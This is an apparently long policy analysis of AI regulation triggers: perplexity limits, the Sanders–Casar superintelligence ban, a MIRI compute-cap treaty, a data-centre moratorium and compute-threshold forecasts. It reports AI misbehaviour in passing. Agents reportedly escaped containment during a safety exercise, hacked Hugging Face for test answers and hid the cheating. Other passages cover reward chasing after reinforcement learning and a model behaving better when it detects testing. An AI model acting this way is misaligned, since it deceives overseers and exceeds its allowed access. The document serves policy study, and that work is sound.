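Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it.

Perplexity's main flaw is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. 机器之心 gives figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score comes from Anthropic's in-house version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

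| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which is more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. All three had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

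Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and a model gives the correct token a typical probability of 50 percent. Its loss is 0.693, which is low enough to cross the limit. If the developer ends pre-training slightly differently and the probability slips to 49 percent, the loss rises to 0.713 and the model is allowed. The developer can then recover the difference during reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't measure.

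Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer loses almost nothing by scoring worse on it. To look weaker on a broad test of the finished model, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie. Davidmanheim partly disagrees, considering perplexity harder to game than most other measures unless a developer deliberately sabotages its score on a known dataset. A secret test set would help against such sabotage, but it would not detect a change to the training run itself.

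Even when companies report honestly, their losses per token aren't directly comparable, because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 195, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.67. The second company would reach a shared limit on loss per token much sooner, with a model that is no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this, and defenders of OpenAI's proposal replied that such adjustments are easy. The companies would also have to use the same test text.

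Kaplan's last objection is that labs under the limit could take a smaller pre-trained model and put it through much heavier reinforcement learning. This might be more dangerous, because a model trained on a badly designed reward can learn to chase scores in ways its developer never wanted. Kaplan cites automated alignment audits of four Claude models that went through later training together. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, had the worst score for misaligned behaviour, 3.19, and the largest, Fable 5.2, had the best, 2.67.

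That evidence is weak because it comes from four models at one company. Kaplan also concedes that Fable 5.2 was the most likely to detect that it was being tested, so its good behaviour may partly be a response to the testing. OpenAI's worry points the other way, since models with stronger pre-training can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Still, the objection about o3 and GPT-4.5 doesn't depend on any of this, and it is enough to rule out perplexity as the only trigger.

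Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, including whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up a lab's own research. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would test unreleased models. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait begins before any public release, so it covers the internal use that a deployment trigger misses.

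### Which of the six kinds of developer are bound

The last column assumes that OpenAI's limits remain voluntary. If a legislature made them binding, it would first have to decide which developers must measure their perplexity, probably based on how much compute they use.

| Developer | S. 2938 | White House scheme | Perplexity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified companies (Google, Meta) | bound for any model above 10^26 | unclear | only if they join |
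| Labs with high revenue (OpenAI, Anthropic) | bound, but only for models above 10^26 | restricted in practice from mid-2026 | OpenAI proposes it; Anthropic wants broader measures |
| Well-funded lab with no product (SSI) | bound once it takes steps to start a run above 10^26 | only if officials designate its model | only if it joins, but could apply before release |
| Mid-sized or foreign open-weight developers (Mistral, DeepSeek) | exempt on the older estimates of their compute | only if officials designate their models | only if they join |
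| Start-up that fine-tunes | exempt, unless it substantially changes a model above 10^26 | very unlikely | exempt, because it does no pre-training |
| University groups | exempt in practice, though not by law | very unlikely | exempt in practice |

S. 2938 would put more duties on SSI than the state laws or the FRONTIER Act, because the bill has no revenue test and its duty to take part doesn't depend on a release. SSI's best defence would be that a model it keeps for its own researchers is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". That would be hard to maintain, because SSI has raised billions from investors who presumably expect it to sell a product.

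Under the bill, one training run above 10^26 operations would bring Anthropic into the programme, but Claude models trained with less compute would still need no government test before release.

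## Proposed bans and pauses: capability definitions, compute caps and data centres

Almost every rule described so far lets a developer continue its work if it reports, submits to tests or pays for an audit. Three proposals, none of them in force, would instead make developers stop. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban AI systems based on what they can do. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute. An earlier Sanders bill would halt the construction of data centres without restricting the models themselves.

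### How the Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently, ban any system that shows certain warning signs, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written rules for it.

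According to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system counts as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors had used a broader definition three weeks earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The difference matters because a model that writes, translates and programs as well as a competent professional arguably matches people across a broad range of tasks, but doesn't beat them at most tasks.

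Neither wording specifies which people an AI system should be compared with. Today's leading models beat an average adult at most written tests, but beating the best specialist in most fields is far harder. It would be hard to prove that a system meets the other description, about destroying or disempowering humanity, because nobody can test that directly. A regulator would have to infer the answer from smaller experiments, and a developer charged with a crime would dispute those inferences.

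### The precursor traits

The ban on warning signs is much broader. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. Deployment includes use inside the company.

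Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw the models that leading labs already have. Its main evidence is a press release in which the sponsors wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Both abilities are on the list. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more traits on the list. The table compares these five with current models.

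| Trait | Do current leading models have it? |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | yes, if automating part of the work is enough |
| Hacking into computers | yes |
| Giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | depends on how much help counts |
| Deceiving humans | yes, on an ordinary reading |
| Modifying its own functions | unclear |

Hacking is the easiest case. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the company Hugging Face, looking for answers to their assignment. The agents also tried to hide the cheating, which is good evidence of deception too. Because this happened in a test, it is only indirect evidence about the products that customers use, but the ban does not depend on whether a model is for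 sale.

Automated research is harder to assess. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that Anthropic's models have recently improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company uses AI in its own research. Doubling the pace might or might not "greatly" accelerate research, but Reason points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. A defence lawyer could reasonably answer that the bill refers to automating the *process* of research, which suggests all of it, and that labs still employ researchers. The sponsors' own press release would be evidence against that reading.

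"Uplift" has the same difficulty as the novice trials described under test results. A model that raises a beginner's success rate from 10 to 12 percent has given some help, but a prosecutor would need to know whether that is enough. "Modifying its own functions" could mean a model rewriting its own parameters without permission, or any coding agent editing the instructions it runs on, as agents routinely do.

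Deception is the listed trait that reaches the smallest models. Even an open-weight model that fits on a laptop can write a convincing lie on request. Its owner's best defence is the general phrase in the definition. A court could hold that a listed trait counts only in a form that could lead to superintelligence, which would exclude a chatbot that bluffs at poker. But "could" is an easy condition to meet, and the same phrase might also bring in traits that are not on the list.

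Reason is right about the leading models, because they clearly meet at least one clause and only one is required. Its case is weaker for small models and for the definition of superintelligence.

Under the sponsors' September summary, the new agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. This suggests the sponsors expected existing systems to have some of these capabilities and wanted developers to remove them. A developer might remove hacking ability by filtering the training data and retraining. It is hard to see how one could remove the ability to deceive, since a model that can work out what people believe can also mislead them.

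### What recklessness adds

Nobody can test a model before training it, but the bill's penalties partly address this problem. They include up to 20 years in prison and, according to Reason, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it without a good reason.

If a lab's current model can already hack into computers, its managers can hardly say they didn't foresee that a larger version would have the same ability. They would risk prison from the first day of training it, so the ban would work as a ban on training for any lab near the frontier. A university group that trains a small model has much less reason to expect it to have that ability, and probably isn't reckless.

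The summary also proposes "the corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. By comparison, California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Penalties as severe as the summary's would lead developers to avoid any work that came close to meeting a definition, so vague wording would also stop work that a court would have allowed.

### The pause at 10^25 operations

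The pause would apply to advanced AI systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained on 10^25 or more operations, Stan reports. The EU and Anthropic's proposal use the same figure. Neither of the sponsors' announcements mentions a revenue or spending test, so a ten-person start-up with a model above the threshold would have to stop along with Google.

The pause would take effect immediately and last until the department had filled its posts and written its rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The pause would therefore turn into a licensing system, and its length would depend on how quickly the government could hire. An administration could end the pause sooner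 by quickly staffing the department with people who don't believe in the law, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

The definition refers to the system, apparently regardless of who supplied the compute. On a literal reading, the start-up that fine-tunes a 400-billion-parameter model would have to stop too, because that model was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations. It could continue if it switched to the 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained with 7.2 × 10^23.

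A threshold of 10^25 operations would also miss some strong models. DeepSeek published the size of its V3 model, on which it built R1, and the amount of training data. From these, the usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the pause's threshold. Bommasani and colleagues placed this model family among the world's most capable in early 2025. A lab that trained models with this little compute could continue throughout the pause. The ban on precursor traits would stop it, which is the best argument for having both the ban and the threshold.

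The ban appears to outlast the pause, and it has no compute threshold. If the leading models all have at least one banned trait, the department couldn't approve any of them. Its charters would then be useful only for large models that can't hack, deceive or help much with AI research.

### Why the sponsors define the danger itself

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors argue that companies are losing control of systems they don't fully understand. They cite escapes by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and note that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its own breach. Casar says Congress "should immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control".

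A ban with a capability trigger also makes compulsory the kind of promise that AI companies have already made. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if a system became too dangerous for the available safeguards. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. These pledges depend on what a model can do compared with how well its developer can contain it, not on the number of computing operations. Casar told reporters that relying on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

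There are good arguments for defining a ban by capability. A ban needs public support, and people can understand a rule against machines that nobody can control more easily than a rule against 10^25 operations. A capability definition also covers the low-cost lab that every combination of compute, revenue and spending thresholds missed in the first section. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes supporters who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

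The breadth creates uncertainty, and even sympathetic critics have balked at it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. He was responding to the September summary, which had a wider definition. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors and asked for "a more measured approach".

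The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI. Reason notes that the Sanders–Casar bill uses that term once and never defines it. A narrower bill would have to define the term and specify how much of the research an AI may do before the law counts it as improving itself.

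### A treaty that would cap training at 10^24 operations

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Training a leading model takes roughly 10^27 operations, about a thousand times the cap on training runs. OpenAI's computing fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed 10^24 operations in 24 minutes.

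The cap is low because of the treaty's purpose. The treaty is meant to stop progress at the frontier, while most laws with a compute threshold are meant to supervise it. A cap at the level of today's best models would not stop progress, because developers get more out of the same compute every year. The treaty's drafters also think a mistake could kill everyone, so they want a wide margin between what the treaty allows and what might be dangerous. People could keep using existing models, which makes the cap less drastic than it looks.

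A low cap also makes checking easier. The draft would put clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips under monitoring. At the working speed assumed in the first section, a hidden cluster just below that size would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. It could reach the 10^23 limit on further training in about six months, so monitoring is a weaker safeguard for that limit.

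The tighter limit on further training addresses a gap in rules that count only the original run. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model after pre-training, as it apparently did with OpenAI's o1, so without a separate limit a lab could keep improving its existing 10^27 model for years. The draft would also restrict what scientists may study, prohibiting research that leads toward superintelligence, because better algorithms could make any compute cap ineffective.

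### Which past models exceed the treaty's cap

The table estimates each model's training compute from its published parameter count and dataset size, to show which models fall above or below 10^24 FLOP. It uses the same formula as before, counting only the active parameters for DeepSeek's sparse models.

| Model | Developer and year | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Above 10^24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
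| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | no |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta, 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | no |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek, 2024 | 21 billion active | 8.1 trillion | 1.02 × 10^24 | barely |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI, 2025 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | yes |
| PaLM | Google, 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | yes |
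| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, 2024 | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | yes |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities, 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | yes |

Mistral Large 2 is about 21 times over the cap and Llama 3.1-405B about 38 times.

Two of the models above the line come from outside the industry. One is from the Allen Institute, a non-profit. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the other, Apertus, with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. These developers publish their models so that others can study how such systems work. Neither is a frontier model, and both fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The claim that compute thresholds spare universities holds at 10^25 or 10^26, but Apertus shows that it fails at 10^24 for the largest academic projects.

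Most academic work would still stay below the cap, since 10^24 operations cost about $1.25 million at the prices used so far. Start-ups that train their own models are more likely to reach it, because many can raise that much. With 15 trillion training tokens, a common amount, the cap allows a model of about 11 billion parameters. A start-up that trained a 12-billion-parameter translation model on that much text would break the treaty.

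The start-up that fine-tunes is further below the threshold of 10^23 operations. Fine-tuning its legal model took 2.4 × 10^21 operations, so it could fine-tune the 400-billion-parameter model on about 42 billion tokens, 42 times as many as it used, before reaching the threshold.

Whether the cap is too low depends on two of the proposal's claims, that superintelligence could kill everyone and that nobody can say how much compute it needs. If both are true, losing Apertus is a small loss by comparison, but if either is false, the treaty stops useful public research for almost no gain in safety. The case for the cap is weaker because the figure can't be derived from evidence about any particular danger. A cap of 3 × 10^24 would have allowed PaLM and OLMo, and the argument for 10^24 instead is that it leaves a larger safety margin. The proposal acknowledges that the political will for such an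 agreement doesn't exist yet.

### A freeze on building data centres

Sanders had proposed a simpler trigger in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, bases its trigger on a building's purpose and how much power it can take. It contains no test of models or companies.

A covered data centre consists of the buildings and equipment on one site, or on connected sites, under common ownership or operation. It must also meet one of these conditions:

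- Someone uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale".
- It has a maximum power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, *and* it can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

A 20-megawatt data centre is large for a university but small for a leading lab. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was equal to about 120 such sites. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, one site could run some 14,000 of them, which would take about seven months to perform 10^26 operations. The rack threshold identifies AI hardware fairly well, because a server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so two in a rack can reach it.

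The conditions are joined by "or", so a facility has to meet only one of them. The condition about power doesn't mention AI, so it would cover a liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting or a large bitcoin mine. The condition about use has no minimum size, and the bill doesn't define "at scale". A three-megawatt building that serves a popular chatbot might qualify, but a university server room where a few dozen students train small models probably wouldn't.

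From the day of enactment, nobody could start or continue building a covered data centre, or upgrade an existing one. The freeze would last until Congress passes laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement and share the industry's wealth with the public. Future data centres would also have to meet conditions on electricity bills, the climate, local consent, subsidies and union jobs. One of the new laws would have to expressly end the freeze. With that many conditions, the freeze could last for many years.

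The trigger is easy to check because a construction site is visible from the road, whereas only the company and its cloud provider can see a training run. The bill would let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but it sets no fine.

### What the freeze leaves running

S. 4214 does not stop developers from training or releasing models in existing data centres. In a year, a tenth of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents can perform about 2.2 × 10^27 operations, more than twice the compute used to train a leading model. The freeze would not stop the biggest labs from advancing, but it would slow their plans, since OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026 is about three times its commitment for 2025.

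The freeze would constrain a challenger more. Suppose a new lab has 20,000 chips and OpenAI has 87 times as many. Without the freeze, if the new lab increased its chips tenfold in a year while OpenAI tripled its own, the ratio would fall to 26. Under the freeze it would stay at 87, unless the new lab could rent chips from an existing owner. With no new supply, rents would rise. If the hourly price of an H100 doubled to $3.60, a run of 10^26 operations would cost a company renting its chips about $250 million. A company that owns its chips would pay no more than before, though it would give up the rent it could have charged.

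Companies that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, would therefore benefit most. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity and would benefit only until their contracts end. SSI would be the worst off of the well-funded labs. It could go ahead with its planned tenfold increase in compute only if the chips were going into an existing building, and even then installing them might count as an upgrade.

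The bill counts equipment such as server racks as part of the data centre, so replacing old racks with faster ones is probably illegal too. That would limit how long the incumbents' advantage lasts, because their chips would age and they might lose capacity as some failed. If the freeze were still in force after five or six years, it might start to bind the companies it had favoured.

Developers could not easily avoid the freeze by building abroad. The bill would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the freeze. Hardly any country has such laws. Mistral could build a data centre in France but could not get new American chips for it. The export ban would not affect a Chinese developer that buys Chinese-made chips.

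In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders supports the freeze by citing a 2023 call from more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists for labs to pause for six months, and for governments to step in if they refused. The freeze probably makes most sense as a way to press Congress to pass the laws needed to lift it. Companies that want to build would have a strong reason to support those laws, but a company with plenty of capacity and few rivals might prefer that they never pass.

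### Why an exemption costs more in a pause than under a licence

An exemption matters more in a pause than under a licensing rule, because only exempt developers can keep working during a pause. Under a licensing rule, licensed developers also keep working, and an exemption just spares a developer some paperwork.

Suppose the leading lab has trained a model with 10^27 operations, and a smaller, exempt lab has reached 10^26 and multiplies its training compute by ten each year. If a pause stops the leader from scaling up, the smaller lab catches up after one year, and from then on the most advanced developer is one the rule doesn't cover. If the leader instead has a licence and multiplies its compute by four each year, the smaller lab takes about two and a half years to catch up, and the most advanced developer remains under supervision until then.

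Exempting developers by size is riskier in a pause than in a law that requires only reports and evaluations. Anthropic's proposal exempts a lab that spends $800 million a year and sells little, which is tolerable when the duties are reports and evaluations. In a pause, the same exemption would let that lab train models of any size while larger developers waited. A compute cap is safer because it exempts only training runs below the cap. Under the MIRI draft, both a small company and Google could train at 10^23 operations, but the exemption would not let either of them train at 10^27.

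The biggest exemption in the two American bills is for labs in other countries. The Sanders–Casar bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but its pause would start without them. According to the findings in S. 4214, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both said they would favour slowing down if other countries did too. That condition is in the companies' interest, since it may never be met. But the arithmetic above also applies to a lab in another country, and a purely American pause would give such a lab time to catch up. How much that would help the lab depends on its access to chips, which is presumably why both bills include export controls.

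A low threshold leaves fewer gaps, but it restricts developers more under a pause than under a licensing rule. A licensing threshold of 10^24 would delay the Swiss universities by some months and add some legal fees. A ban at 10^24 would stop them from making the next Apertus any larger until the treaty ends, however harmless the model is. To avoid this while still pausing the frontier, a drafter could set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 and watch closely for strong models below it. That works only if somebody finds those models in time, and the EU's experience with designation gives little reason to count on it.

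### Which of the six kinds of developer are bound

| Developer | Ban on precursor traits | Pause at 10^25 | MIRI treaty draft | S. 4214 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified companies (Google, Meta) | bound | bound | bound | can train, can't build |
| Labs with high revenue (OpenAI, Anthropic) | bound | bound | bound | can train, but can't add new sites |
| Well-funded lab with no product (SSI) | bound if its model shows one trait, even in-house | bound at 10^25 | bound above 10^24 | stopped from growing, unless it can rent |
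| Mid-sized or foreign open-weight developers (Mistral, DeepSeek) | bound where US law can reach them | the same, for models at or above 10^25 | bound above 10^24 if their governments join | can build at home, without new US chips |
| Start-up that fine-tunes | bound if the model it downloads shows a trait | bound on a literal reading if the original is above 10^25 | exempt up to 10^23 | exempt, but may pay more rent |
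| University groups | the same as the start-up | exempt in practice | only the largest projects | mostly exempt |

The entries for the start-up and the university under the precursor ban depend on the word "possess". Thousands of people keep copies of open-weight models on their own machines, so no single owner could surrender them all. If one of those models can deceive people in the sense the bill intends, a graduate student with a copy is breaking the same law as the company that trained it. Prosecutors would be very unlikely to bring such a case, but universities tend to follow their lawyers' advice, and many would probably delete their copies.

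Lacking revenue and keeping its model in-house do not help SSI in any of the four columns. Of these designs, only the data-centre freeze would hold SSI back while leaving Google free to train its next model.

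## Whether a compute threshold keeps catching the same developers

A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations stays fixed until someone changes it. It covers more models as training budgets grow, but also misses more of the capable ones as training methods improve. Forecasts and recent models give some idea of how fast both are happening.

### How many models will pass the fixed lines

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives median forecasts of 165 released models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

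They started from the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1 times a year. They assumed developers would spend 40 percent of it on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions, and the table shows the medians.

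| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The last column counts only one year's models, while the other columns are cumulative, so the contrast looks larger than it is. Counting only new models in 2028, about 48 pass 10^25, 34 pass 10^26, and 15 are near the largest run.

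The last column is flat because the growth in total compute cancels out. Suppose the largest run uses 15 percent of a year's training compute, models within a factor of ten of it together use 90 percent, and the average model in that group is 40 percent the size of the largest. The group then has 0.9 ÷ (0.15 × 0.4) = 15 models, whether the industry's total is 10^27 operations or 10^29. These figures are close to the middle of Kumar and Manning's assumptions, so the steady count follows mostly from assuming constant shares.

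The real count has been less steady, at 7, 19, 16 and 11 in the data for 2020 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of 11 such models for 2030, but its scenarios range from 3, if only one or two developers can afford the largest runs, to 56, if investment booms and spreads.

The forecasts for fixed thresholds are also uncertain. Kumar and Manning's 90 percent range for 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10^25, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, which all fell within the predicted ranges, but this is a weak test because they had built the method on data from those same years. Epoch AI's forecast is similar, with about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, but it relies on the same database.

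Neither forecast counts exactly the models that a particular law covers. Kumar and Manning leave out models that other firms have modified and models that companies never release, although California's law can cover unreleased models. Kumar and Manning also include Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe, although the EU's Act does not cover those models.

### From models to developers

Duties fall on companies, and one company can train many models. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, and its list names 12 developers:

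- OpenAI, with eight models
- Google, with six
- Anthropic, with five
- Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection and the Chinese company Zhipu, with two each
- Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and Saudi Aramco, with one each

Three companies therefore account for 19 of the 33 models. Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have a compute estimate above 10^26, though several others have no estimate. Epoch AI could not classify another 22 models because they were too close to 10^25 or too poorly documented.

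If the ratio of models to developers stays the same, the 165 models forecast for 2028 would come from 60 companies. The true number will probably be lower, because companies already over the threshold account for much of each year's growth in models. It would still be several times the "handful of companies" the European Commission described in 2024. Many of the companies that cross the threshold later will probably be smaller than the first ones, as Mistral is smaller than OpenAI and Google.

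The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations may grow more slowly than both forecasts predict. An Anthropic co-founder said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than that. If other leading labs are also getting more out of each operation, strong models below the US threshold may be a bigger problem than large numbers of weak models above it.

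### A line that moves with the largest run

A regulator can keep the number of covered models stable by setting the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's version, the regulator checks how much training compute the largest existing model used and, for the next three months, applies extra duties to any new model that used at least a tenth as much. A threshold can also be based on rank. In its own research, Epoch AI defines a "frontier" model as one that was among the ten largest when it came out.

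*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that even the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a few systems. None of the laws and bills covered so far raises it automatically, although some let officials raise it.

Suppose, to keep the numbers round, that the largest run in 2026 takes 10^27 operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run in 2028 would take 2.5 × 10^28 operations. A moving threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be 10^26 in 2026, the same as the US figure, and 2.5 × 10^27 in 2028. The table applies this threshold to five imaginary developers.

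| Developer | Largest run in 2026 | Largest run in 2028 | Fixed at 10^25 | Fixed at 10^26 | Moving, a tenth of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^28 | both years | both years | both years |
| Close rival | 3 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^27 | both years | both years | both years |
| Lab that repeats a run of the same size | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | both years | both years | 2026 only |
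| Mid-sized open-weight developer | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | both years | 2028 only | neither year |
| Start-up that trains its own models | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | 2028 only | neither year | neither year |

The fixed thresholds cover more of the smaller developers as their budgets grow. The moving threshold leaves them out, but it also stops covering the lab in the third row, even though that lab's 2028 model is at least as capable as the one it had to report on two years earlier. If the earlier model could help someone make a biological weapon, the later one can too.

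Kumar and Manning note that the choice depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the largest. For weapons, the danger comes mostly from the absolute amount. Releasing older sizes makes sense only if something else has changed, such as better defences or good evidence that models of that size are safe.

The practical drawback is that developers can't know in advance whether the rule will cover them. Suppose a company begins a six-month run of 2 × 10^26 operations in January, when the largest existing model took 10^27. The threshold is 10^26, so the company hires an auditor. In April a rival finishes a run of 3 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26, and the company no longer needs the audit. If the company had instead expected the rival to finish on time and made no preparations, a delay in the rival's run could leave it needing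 an audit it hadn't arranged.

The size of the largest run may also be secret. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A regulator who relied on that figure would set the threshold at 5 × 10^25, half the threshold in the example.

Grok 4 used hardly more compute than Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies were no longer getting enough from larger pre-training runs, which the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seemed to support. If the largest run stops growing, a threshold that moves with it stops rising too, and it then covers more developers as they catch up, just as a fixed threshold does.

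A regulator could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing a threshold once a year and applying it to every training run that starts that year. The threshold would then lag behind the largest run by up to a year and cover somewhat more models than intended, but this seems acceptable because it would let developers plan.

### Why equal compute does not mean equal ability

A fixed number of operations produces a more capable model every year, mainly because algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that, for language models, these improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. At that rate, by October 2026 a developer could match a 10^26-operation run that used 2023 algorithms with one-sixteenth of the compute, or about 6 × 10^24 operations,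 which is below even the EU's lower threshold. This is only a rough estimate because the research behind the rate is a few years old.

Chinese open-weight models give more recent evidence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses only 49 billion of them for each token. By the usual formula, its pre-training would reach 10^25 operations only after about 34 trillion tokens, more than twice what DeepSeek used for V3. Three months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that a new base model performed about as well as V4-Pro while using far fewer parameters per token, partly because of better training data. Using fewer parameters per token reduces the compute per token, but total compute also depends on the amount of data.

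*GLM-5* (2026) describes a model with 40 billion active parameters from another Chinese developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). A model of that size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the EU line. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked its successor, GLM-5.3, first among open-weight models for cybersecurity skills, six to seven months behind the best closed models. If GLM-5.3 has about as many active parameters as GLM-5, it may well be below 10^25. No American threshold would then cover it, and the EU could bring it into the upper tier only by designating it individually.

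Distillation further weakens the link between compute and ability, because the smaller model gains from computation that doesn't count toward its own total. New York once had a clause covering such models but dropped it.

**Training after pre-training** can also make models with similar compute totals perform very differently. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, current methods can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 operations might therefore perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26. The EU and California count the operations spent on reinforcement learning, but relatively few operations can add a lot of ability. Epoch AI does not use its benchmark method to estimate the compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 because they differ too much from older models in this respect.

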